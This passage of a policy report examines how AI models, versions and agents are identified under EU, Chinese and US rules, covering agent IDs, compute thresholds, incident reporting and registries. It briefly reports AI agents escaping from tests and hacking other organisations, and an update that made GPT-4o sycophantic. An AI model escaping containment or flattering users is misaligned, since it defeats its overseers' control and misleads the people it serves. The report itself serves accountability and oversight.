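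The bank also has to be sure that nobody has tampered with the ID, forged it or attached a genuine one to a different agent. The last of these is the most dangerous for innocent people, since the bank might blame the user whose agent the ID belongs to. Chan and colleagues warn that an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

A genuine ID can still lead to outdated information. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the first release. An ID that linked to the card would have given the bank test results for a different version.

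Instance IDs also create privacy risks that version identifiers mostly avoid, since millions of people can share a model version and its name reveals little about any of them. With an instance ID, companies could recognise the same agent on many websites and learn its user's habits, much as they do with cookies. Advertisers or political campaigns might then try to influence the agent. Thieves could target a provider's list of which ID belongs to which customer, and a government could demand to see it. Services might also rank users by their agents' records.

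Because of the risks of instance IDs, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people. Even there, they would let services slow down agents without IDs but not block them. They leave open how people who run models on their own computers would get an ID.

The agent products of 2026 have identifiers, but these do not necessarily show which model the agent uses. In September, Google replaced the agent antigravity-preview-05-2026 with antigravity-preview-09-2026. Its changelog lists the renamed tools in detail but does not name the model behind either agent. OpenAI's API has a safety_identifier field, which OpenAI says identifies the end user. It helps the company connect blocked requests from one person but does not identify the agent or the version.

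An agent can also change while it is running. Since October 30, 2026, developers have been able to replace the tools in an existing session of OpenAI's Agents API, and they can change GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort mid-conversation. To reconstruct the fraudulent payment, the bank's investigators would need the session's identifier, the exact time of the order, and a log of the model version, tools and settings in use at that moment.

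## The European Union: one legal model, many versions

Even if investigators know exactly which version of a model an agent was running, EU law may not treat that version as a separate model. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of "general-purpose AI models" to keep their documentation up to date, among other duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. But the Act does not define when an updated model becomes a new one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, filled much of this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

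### One pre-training run, one model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. Pre-training is by far the largest stage for most models so far. Everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers constantly distil, quantise and merge their own models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

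By spring 2025, the name GPT-4o had referred to at least six sets of weights. Because OpenAI had produced the updates by post-training, all six would be one model under the guidelines. Products with different names can also be one legal model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 are one if Anthropic built them on the same pre-training run, and two otherwise. A customer who doesn't know how a company trained its products can't work out how many legal models the company has.

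### When somebody else changes the model

A different rule applies when a company modifies another company's model. The modifying company becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

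Suppose Harbour 1.0, the invented open model, has 100 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One third of that is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Who trains Harbour 1.0 further | Extra tokens | Extra computing | Share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimWriter's maker | 500 million | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.005% | No new provider |
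| A hospital supplier | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | The supplier becomes a provider |
| Harbour's own developer | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | Still the same model |

The hospital supplier and Harbour's developer do the same amount of training, but only the supplier takes on new duties. These duties cover only the change it made, so the supplier would document its own 4 trillion tokens, not the original 10 trillion.

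When a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's servers, it is less clear who has modified it. The Commission would decide case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. A fine-tune that stays on OpenAI's platform could therefore count as a modification by OpenAI.

If the supplier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute Harbour's developer used to train the model, the Commission applies a much lower threshold. For a model like Harbour, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, where 10²³ FLOP is the level above which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose. The supplier would then become a provider after training on about 56 billion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore cause its customers to become providers after about one-sixtieth as much training.

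The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable, which brings in the duties on systemic risk. For a merged model, the Commission counts the training of the models that went into it. Merging Harbour 1.0 with a separately trained model that had taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, although the merging itself took almost no computing. People often merge models that share a parent, and it is unclear from the guidelines whether to count the parent's training twice. For a distilled model, the teacher's training does not count. The computing used to generate unpublished training examples does, but a student that learned nearly everything from a powerful teacher could still fall well below the threshold.

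The one-third indicator also misses small changes with large effects. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests takes very little computing. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, so somebody who does this to a very capable open model could in principle become its provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing. Anyone relying on that answer would conclude that removing the refusals carried no duties. The EU's medical device rules are stricter here, because a software change that affects safety needs a new device identifier however little work it took.

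Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle who must document changes below the threshold. By implication, the duty stays with the original provider, who may know nothing about the change. Orrick sees a possible exception when the modifier sells the result under its own name, as ClaimWriter's maker does. If neither company updates the documentation, nobody has recorded what ClaimWriter learned from its extra training.

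Orrick also notes that the guidelines leave open whether several small modifications are counted together. If the hospital supplier trained Harbour on another trillion tokens each year, it would pass the one-third threshold in the fourth year, but only if the Commission added the years together. Two companies could also each do half the training in the 40% case, one after the other. The final weights might change as much, but neither company would pass the threshold on its own.

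Orrick recommends that providers use contracts to require customers to report their fine-tuning. This could work for commercial models, but it is risky for open ones. The Act exempts open models from some duties only if people can freely use, modify and distribute them, so a developer who adds conditions could lose the exemption.

### Many versions in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The part for models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recognises that the same model can have many versions. They may differ in fine-tuning, in the tools they can use or in their safeguards, so a "version" here can include part of the serving configuration as well as the weights. The meaning of "model" depends on the context:

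| Context | What "model" covers |
|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | All the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the same ones with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use |
| Comparing models with each other | A single version |
| Elsewhere | The version or versions that the context requires |

This makes sense for risk assessment, because a provider that tested only the version with the best safeguards would miss what a thief could do with the others. But the flexible wording is a problem when someone needs to know exactly which version a document covers.

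Before releasing a model, a company that has signed this part of the Code gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a "Model Report". The report describes the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. It also includes the system prompt and justifies the decision to release the model.

The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer can be grounds if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. If the update is needed because of a deliberate change, the provider must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing that change. The most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update has a version number, a date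 and a list of changes, but the number identifies the report, not the model.

The rule depends on the provider noticing that a change matters. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o would be subtle, and its pre-launch tests looked good. With the same evidence, a company following the Code could decide in good faith not to update its report. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code to keep answers short. That change probably would not have required an updated report either, since nothing suggests that it made the model more dangerous.

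### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code reduces the work for a model that is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed. The older model, called the safe reference model, must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The provider must know the older model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

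For each systemic risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think that it has increased.

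Suppose a company has assessed version 2.0 of a closed model, Harbour Max, and wants to release a quantised version, 2.1. The model and the scores below are invented.

| Test | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | 81.2% | 81.0% |
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | 46% | 46% |
| Dangerous requests refused | 99% | 93% |

Version 2.1 passes the second condition because its capabilities have not improved. It should fail the third, since it answers 7% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. But the company knows this only if it has retested the model's refusals. The quick tests that the Code prescribes measure capabilities, so they would not have shown the change.

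Independent external evaluators do not have to test a qualifying model for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, it is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. An outsider may then find no evaluation of version 2.1 except its comparison with 2.0. If 2.0 later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another reference model or meet the ordinary requirements.

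These comparisons use exact versions. If every new release must match version 2.0, for example, small losses will eventually add up to a visible decline. If each release only had to match the one before, the refusal rate could fall from 99% to 93% in six steps that each looked negligible.

### A form with a unique identifier

The Code also has a *Model Documentation Form*, which covers general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. The entries below show how the developer of Harbour Max might fill in four of its rows.

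| Row | Invented entry | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Harbour Max 2; public versions harbour-max-2.0 and harbour-max-2.1 | AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model |
| Authenticity | Web address of the API | AI Office, national authorities |
| Release date | March 3, 2026 | AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model |
| Dependencies | N/A | AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model |

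The first row is close to a registry entry. In it, the provider gives a unique identifier for the model and the names of all the public versions that the document covers. The list of names is necessary because one identifier can cover several versions. Meta released the model in the example, "Llama 3.1-405B", in both a base version and one trained to follow instructions. However, no rule prevents a provider from listing an alias. If the developer entered "harbour-max-latest", the list would be out of date as soon as the alias pointed to a different version.

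The evidence of authenticity is weaker for hosted models. The form suggests a secure hash for downloadable files and, for a hosted service, the address to which customers send requests. A provider can replace the weights behind an address at any time, and many models can share one address. The developer of Harbour Max could also supply a hash of its weights, but the form does not require this. Providers need to supply evidence of authenticity only "where available", and they do not have to give it to companies that build on the model.

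The dependencies row is where the provider lists the general-purpose models it modified or fine-tuned and, if necessary, their versions. This would record the link that an insurer using ClaimWriter needs. But only providers have to document their models, and ClaimWriter's maker would not normally count as a provider because it used only 0.005% of the computing used in Harbour's original training. It is also unclear from the row whether the maker of a distilled model has to name the teacher model.

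Harbour 1.0 might not need the form either. The Act exempts providers of open models without systemic risk from most of its documentation duties if the licence is genuinely free and the developer does not charge for the model. The European Commission says this is because open models are already transparent, since anyone can inspect their weights and published information. That is fair for the original files, but open models are also the most likely to have thousands of altered copies, and inspecting weights does not reveal which of two commits a fine-tuner downloaded.

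Where the form applies, the public doesn't see it. Companies that build on a model receive their part without asking, while the authorities must request theirs. Patients who want to report a harmful answer and editors at incident databases cannot use the form to look up a version.

### What an incident report must identify

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. The European Commission includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It also includes serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, such as theft of its weights. Under the European Commission's Code, the time allowed for the first report starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

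| What the model led to | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report must name "the model involved in the serious incident" and give the start and end dates, the harm and the chain of events. An analysis of the causes, including the inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, can come later. The final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

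The better reading is that the answer must identify the version, because under the glossary the meaning depends on context, and investigating an incident usually requires the version. The Code also warns that companies can lose or overwrite relevant information before they become aware of an incident, so they should record it beforehand. But the wording does not explicitly require a version identifier. A company could argue that "Harbour Max 2" is sufficient, since that is the model's name in law, and a busy company with two days to report could easily leave the version out. The reporting template could solve this simply, with separate boxes for the version, the system prompt and the active safeguards.

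Even a vague report is useful if the company has good logs, because the AI Office knows when the incident happened and can ask which version was running at the time. Companies must keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years. This makes the EU scheme stronger than a public form that relies on the user's memory. Its weak point is derivatives, because ClaimWriter's maker has no duty to report under these rules. Providers promise only to make it easier for such companies to report incidents to them or to the authorities.

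The Commission is already dealing with incidents in which the exact model version could matter. In October 2026 it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, refers to the systems involved as "an OpenAI agent" and an Anthropic model, without giving a version for either.

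Whether the Act applies may depend on which model was involved. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover tests. But if the model in a test was a new version built on the same pre-training run as a product already on sale, the Commission could argue that the new version was a stage in the life of a model on the market. A model pre-trained from scratch would be easier to defend as research. This is only one possible argument, and the Commission has not announced its position. One of the events behind the SAFE proposal involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so the outcome of a real case could depend on how released and unreleased versions are related.

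### Public lists of systems and models

The AI Act provides for two public lists, neither of which is a register of model versions. One is a database of high-risk AI systems, which are complete products for sensitive purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company must enter such a product's trade name and any other reference needed to identify and trace it. The database has no separate field for the general-purpose model inside the product. If someone found that a version of Harbour Max discriminated against older applicants, the database would not show which CV-sorting products used it.

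Companies have little reason to fill in the database yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems such as CV-sorting software now apply from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months. The chapter on the database has applied since August 2, 2026, along with most of the Act, but the duty to register depends on a system counting as high-risk.

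The omnibus did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, because it rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2, 2026. A technical standard could eventually define what counts as a version and how to identify it, but European Parliament Research reported that, as of October, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies for any standard on these models.

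The other list is of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to publish it and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission had published one by December 2026. When the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter finished in July 2025, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the rules would cover, and said they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers.

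A list of this kind would probably contain one entry for each legal model. Providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and they mainly supply an estimate of the compute and an explanation of how they calculated it. Under the guidelines, providers do not have to submit a new notification each time they retrain a listed model. A reader could therefore learn that Harbour Max 2 came under the rules, but not that version 2.1 had replaced 2.0.

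### Renaming, paperwork and old test results

The broad definition prevents a provider from escaping its duties by renaming a model. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10²⁴ for post-training. If the company could call the result a new model and count only the second stage, the model would fall far below the threshold for systemic risk. Under the guidelines, both stages count and the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company must notify the Commission. It also remains responsible for versions that it no longer advertises but still offers to customers.

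The definition also reduces paperwork. OpenAI updated chat-latest three times between August and November 2026. Writing a full set of documents for every update would take a lot of work and repeat most of the facts about the architecture and pre-training data. One document that the company keeps current is easier to write and probably easier for a regulator to read. Companies might also delay safety fixes if each update required a new set of documents.

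But the broad definition also creates a loophole. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. A company that released a model in July 2025 could apparently keep retraining it until the summer of 2027 and claim the 2027 deadline for every new version. A rival that started a new pre-training run in September 2025 would have to comply from the day it released the model. This advantage will disappear in August 2027, but until then the Commission needs to know which pre-training run each version comes from.

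The more lasting objection is that test results can become outdated without anyone outside noticing. If a laboratory publishes an evaluation of "Harbour Max 2" in March and the developer retrains the model in May, the name on the evaluation is still legally correct. The AI Office might receive an updated Model Report, but the European Commission's Code requires a public summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A hospital that relies on the March evaluation may never learn that it covers weights no longer in use.

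The definition also makes it harder for the Commission to write a precise order when it requires a provider to withdraw a model from the market. If version 2.1 had a dangerous fault and 2.0 did not, an order against "Harbour Max 2" would remove both. An order against the name harbour-max-2.1 would be narrower, but the company could release the same weights under the name harbour-max-2.2 unless the order also identified them by hash.

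The EU could solve these problems without treating every update as a new legal model. The Commission could keep one set of duties for everything that comes from a pre-training run and require a separate identifier for each version. Providers that follow the Code should find this fairly easy, since the Code's security measures already include an internal registry of every device and location that holds a copy of their unreleased weights. Providers would still have to tell customers and evaluators which version they were using, and the EU would have to separately require the makers of derivatives such as ClaimWriter to record the parent.

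## China: filing numbers for algorithms and generative AI services

China gives public AI services an official number and requires companies to display it. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had a filing number, and officials had registered another 955 applications that use such services, according to a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator (国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). No other government appears to run a numbering system for AI on this scale.

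### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

China first assigned filing numbers to algorithms that choose which videos, news or products people see. The CAC and three other agencies issued the rules for these algorithms on December 31, 2021 (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The rules require services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to file. An earlier CAC regulation gives forums, chat groups, short videos and live streams as examples. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao advise companies to read these terms broadly, because any service that provides information to the public might qualify.

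A company has ten working days after launching a service to file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and a text for publication. If the filing is complete, the authorities issue a number within 30 working days and publish the entry. The company must then display the number clearly on its website or app, with a link to the entry. The filing website opened on March 1, 2022, and lets ordinary users look up filings, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

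In January 2023, new rules on "deep synthesis", which covers software that generates text, voices, images or video, extended the filing requirement to companies that only supply the technology. The law firm Han Kun (2023) concluded that both the company running an app and the company supplying the underlying model must file. One chatbot can therefore have two algorithm filings.

### The separate filing for generative AI

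The 2021 rules already required a security assessment from services that can influence public opinion. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, applied both this requirement and the algorithm filing to generative AI. For these services, the assessment is now part of a separate, more demanding procedure that companies complete in addition to the algorithm filing. Applications that only call a model with an existing filing can use an easier procedure called registration.

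| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Providers of recommendation and content-generating services, and their technical suppliers | Companies that offer the public a model they developed, fine-tuned or host themselves | Companies whose application directly calls a filed model |
| Who decides | National or provincial office of the CAC | Provincial office, then the national CAC | Local office |
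| Main papers | Self-assessment, letter of commitment, text for publication | Security assessment, details of training data, rules for labelling the data, blocked keywords, test questions | Much the same, without the security assessment |
| Result | Algorithm filing number | Filing number | "Launch number" |

The division between the last two columns follows AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a commercial guide. The Guangzhou city government's guide describes the required documents and the review. For a full filing, the company tests its own model and sends the results to the provincial office, along with accounts that officials can use. Officials then run their own safety tests. If the model fails, the company must revise its documents or adjust the model and apply again. If it passes, the national CAC reviews the documents and the technology again before issuing a number.

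The company must supply test accounts with and without its additional moderation, so officials can see what the model would answer if that moderation failed. The EU's Code of Practice similarly asks providers to assess model versions with few or no safeguards.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reports that many firms now only have to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, quoted in the same piece, writes that regulators began treating registration more like licensing. Guangzhou's account of the full filing supports Sheehan, since officials can withhold the number until the company changes the model. Zhang's description better fits the lighter registration.

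Both lists have grown quickly:

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not yet counted |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two counts of filed services come from Cui (2025), a *China Daily* article. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for 2025, and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the August totals. In September and October 2026, there were 224 registrations and 133 new filings. As more applications depend on another company's model, the link between the application's number and that model becomes more important.

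### From Apple's number to a model

Apple Intelligence, the AI features Apple planned to launch in mainland China in December 2026, has the filing number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, according to the technology news report *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (快科技, 2026). The number contains the place of filing and the name of the service (*zhineng* means "intelligence"), followed by what look like a date, June 16, 2025, and a serial number, 0057. Apple completed the filing on July 8, 2026, so the date may be when it applied. No part of the number appears to identify a model version.

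Suppose a user receives a dangerous answer from a model filed by Apple Technology Development (Shanghai). The user can look up the filing number in the CAC's public list and quickly find out who is responsible. According to DataGuidance's *China*, the list gives the model name, the company that filed, the company's location and the filing number.

Users have to rely on news reports to identify the underlying model. 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Apple trained a language model for China with Alibaba's support. Alibaba has also said that Apple Intelligence will include its Qwen models, which users can reach through Siri, the writing tools and the image features. One filing number therefore seems to cover models from two companies, and users cannot tell from it which company's model produced an answer.

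Looking up Alibaba would not be enough either. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 66 registrations by Alibaba and only three by DeepSeek. Alibaba's registrations cover many kinds of product, so an investigator would need more than the name "Qwen" to find the right one. For features that run on the phone itself, the iPhone's software version might be more useful, if Apple updates the models behind them only with the operating system.

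Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company filed the carmaker's in-car assistant in its own name, although the assistant uses Douyin's Skylark model, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Here, too, the entry identifies the company responsible to the regulator, but a driver needs the city's announcement to learn where the model came from.

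The CAC's notice requires applications to show which filed or registered service they use, including the model's name and a filing number or launch number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. This should make an application's model easier to find, but if the application shows only its own launch number, users still have to search for the model's filing by name.

### What happens when the model changes

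Under the 2021 rules, a company must report any change in its "filed information" within ten working days, and the 2023 measures apply the same procedure to generative AI. A company must therefore report a model update only if it makes the filed information inaccurate. Neither the 2021 rules nor the 2023 measures require a new filing number for new weights.

A company that renames its chatbot clearly has to report the change. If it retrains the chatbot on a new kind of data, it arguably has to report that too, because the filed description of the training data may be out of date. But further training on similar data could change the chatbot's behaviour without making anything in the filing wrong. The rules set no threshold for changes in performance or safety, unlike the EU's rules for medical software.

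Apple's filing originally covered only phones, and extending the service to other devices did lead to an official step. 第一财经's *Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026) reported that Shanghai's internet regulator announced on November 9, 2026 that Apple had completed the filing for tablets and laptops. The announcement described these as two new "scenarios" for the same service, and 快科技's report mentions only the July filing number.

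The CAC counted one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, and its notice does not name the service. More than 1,100 services were already on the list, and large developers update their models every few months or more often. Provincial offices may have processed other changes that the notice leaves out, but most new weights probably do not lead to a public change in the record. The number probably identifies a service offered by a particular company, which can run successive model versions under the same number.

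The authorities can still find out which version was running. Under the 2023 measures, providers must cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help. An official who has the filing number and the time of an answer can demand the company's logs, but members of the public and independent researchers cannot.

### Labels inside generated content

Someone who finds an AI-generated picture on social media without knowing which app produced it cannot use the filing number that the app displays. China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, address this by requiring visible notices on many kinds of generated content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata (data stored alongside the content). The hidden label must state that the content is AI-generated, give the provider's name or code, and include a reference number for the item.

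An investigator can use the label to trace the picture to the company. If the company has kept suitable logs, it can then use the reference number to look up the model version. However, the measures do not require the label to name the model or version, and a screenshot will normally lose the metadata.

The authorities have been enforcing these rules. *China TMT*, an update for late 2025 from the law firm Bird & Bird, lists missing visible and hidden labels among the problems the CAC was targeting. In February 2026 the regulator announced strict action against false information without AI labels, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

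### Penalties for missing and false numbers

Under the 2021 rules, the authorities can warn a company that fails to file or to display its number and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend updates to its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most roughly $14,000). A company that obtains a filing with false papers also loses the filing.

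Losing access to customers is a much greater threat to a large company than the fine. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public AI services that have not filed, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. App stores must also check compliance before listing a service, whereas American hospitals had no similar duty to check device codes.

It is harder to say how often companies leave out or invent filing numbers. Merits & Tree's July 2026 bulletin reports that the first phase of a national campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, about nine times the number of services and applications on the official lists at the end of June. But the total does not show how many of those products lacked a valid filing number.

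### Public opinion and the choice of what to number

The stated purposes of the 2021 rules are to promote socialist core values, protect national security, the public interest and people's legal rights, and encourage the healthy development of internet services. The 2023 measures add specific limits on what AI may generate, including a ban on content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They also prohibit discrimination and require providers to respect privacy and make answers more accurate.

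Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group, describes the registry as "first and foremost" a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. The design supports this reading. A service must file if it can influence the public, however weak its model is, and applicants must submit their lists of blocked keywords. By contrast, McKernon and colleagues propose that national governments register only highly capable models.

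This purpose probably explains why China numbers services instead of versions. An official who wants to stop a chatbot from spreading banned content needs to know which company to call, and the order applies whichever model weights the company is using. The same information is useful after an ordinary accident, so people who object to the censorship can still learn from the system, though they would have reason to want it to make more information public. Liu Tianlong (2025), a Chinese law student, criticises the algorithm filings for their unclear scope and the lack of a proper public disclosure system.

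### In-house models and open weights

The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. An insurer whose staff used ClaimWriter only to process claims would not need to file it, even if the model affected thousands of customers.

The gap is larger for open-weight models, because the filing number is not attached to the model files. If 20 companies download the same DeepSeek model, host it themselves and offer it to the Chinese public, each should make its own filing. The public list could then show 20 product names with nothing to indicate that they use the same model. People who download the model abroad do not need a Chinese number. An investigator could not use the list to find users of the popular quantised copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face.

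A Peking University form for registering campus AI projects shows how to record part of the missing link. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model must give the base model's name and official website, and state whether it is Chinese or foreign and whether they obtained it commercially or as free open-source software. If the base model has a filing, they must also give the filing company, date and number. The university could use the answers to find every project that depends on a faulty model. It would still have to ask each team which version it had downloaded, because the form has no field for a commit identifier or a hash.

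## The United States: registering developers, and the proposal to register models

New York requires the largest AI companies to register with the state by January 1, 2027, but does not require them to list their models. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed that national governments keep a central database of frontier models, so that officials would know which models were in use, who was responsible for each, and which ones any new rule should cover.

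### Registration before release

Under the proposal, a developer would have to register a model before letting the public use it. A model would qualify by reaching any one of these thresholds, which McKernon and colleagues offered as examples:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Computing used in training | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Training data | 10¹⁴ tokens |
| Weights in use at any one time | 10¹² |
| Computing used in training, if the model specialises in a high-risk field or has shown that it makes harm in that field easier | 10²³ FLOP |

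The first three numbers were just high enough to leave out every model released before 2024. The last covers fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a model can be dangerous without being large.

An entry would describe the company, the model's size, training data and security, and the results of any tests the developer had run. It would also give each version a unique name, a release date and a status, such as "on the market" or "recalled". Nearly all of this would be confidential. The public could search the registry only to check whether a developer had registered a particular model.

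McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on buyers to enforce the scheme. A company that used a qualifying model would have to check that the developer had registered it, much as American pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. The registry would issue a unique identifier and a digital certificate to make checking easy. Buyers and developers who broke the rules could face fines tied to their annual turnover. American hospitals had no comparable duty with device codes. But a buyer who had checked the registry once could still omit the identifier from an incident report.

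Developers would report information to the registry, most of which they would already have. They would not need a license, and no model would have to pass a test.

### What families do to tracing

McKernon and colleagues would let developers register models in families, because a full entry for each model would mean a lot of repetitive work. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was a family of eight models at publication, and by 2024 at least fifty models could be called GPT-3. They compare family registration to American drug registration, where one entry can cover several strengths of the same medicine.

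Each model family's record would describe its most capable version. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the previous best by some margin, such as 20%, in size, training compute, training data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name. Developers would review their entries twice a year. A version released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family.

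The proposal would hold all members of a family to the same security and openness requirements, to stop companies from putting all their models into one family. The 20% rule would also be weak if officials compared each version only with the one before, because five successive increases of 15% would double the computing used for training without requiring a full entry. The twice-yearly reviews might catch this, but comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry would be simpler.

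McKernon and colleagues suggest linking the registry to a mandatory incident database so that officials could match incidents to models. The short, name-only reports matter more for this than the full entries. If OpenAI had reported a separate name for each update to GPT-4o, an official could have matched a complaint from April 2025 to the sycophantic version. But the proposal does not specify how large a change must be to count as a new version, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

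Even with the right name, the official might find little useful information in the registry. The test results could belong to a larger member of the family, and the 20% rule concerns capability, whereas the problem with that update was the model's manner. The proposal's list of basic information also omits a hash of the weights. Grouping models into families sensibly reduces paperwork, but each version would still need its own identifier, a release date and a note of what had changed.

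### What three states passed

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill focused on AI models. The bill, summarised in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required safety protocols, yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours.

A year later California enacted the narrower SB 53. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

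| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Must large developers register? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

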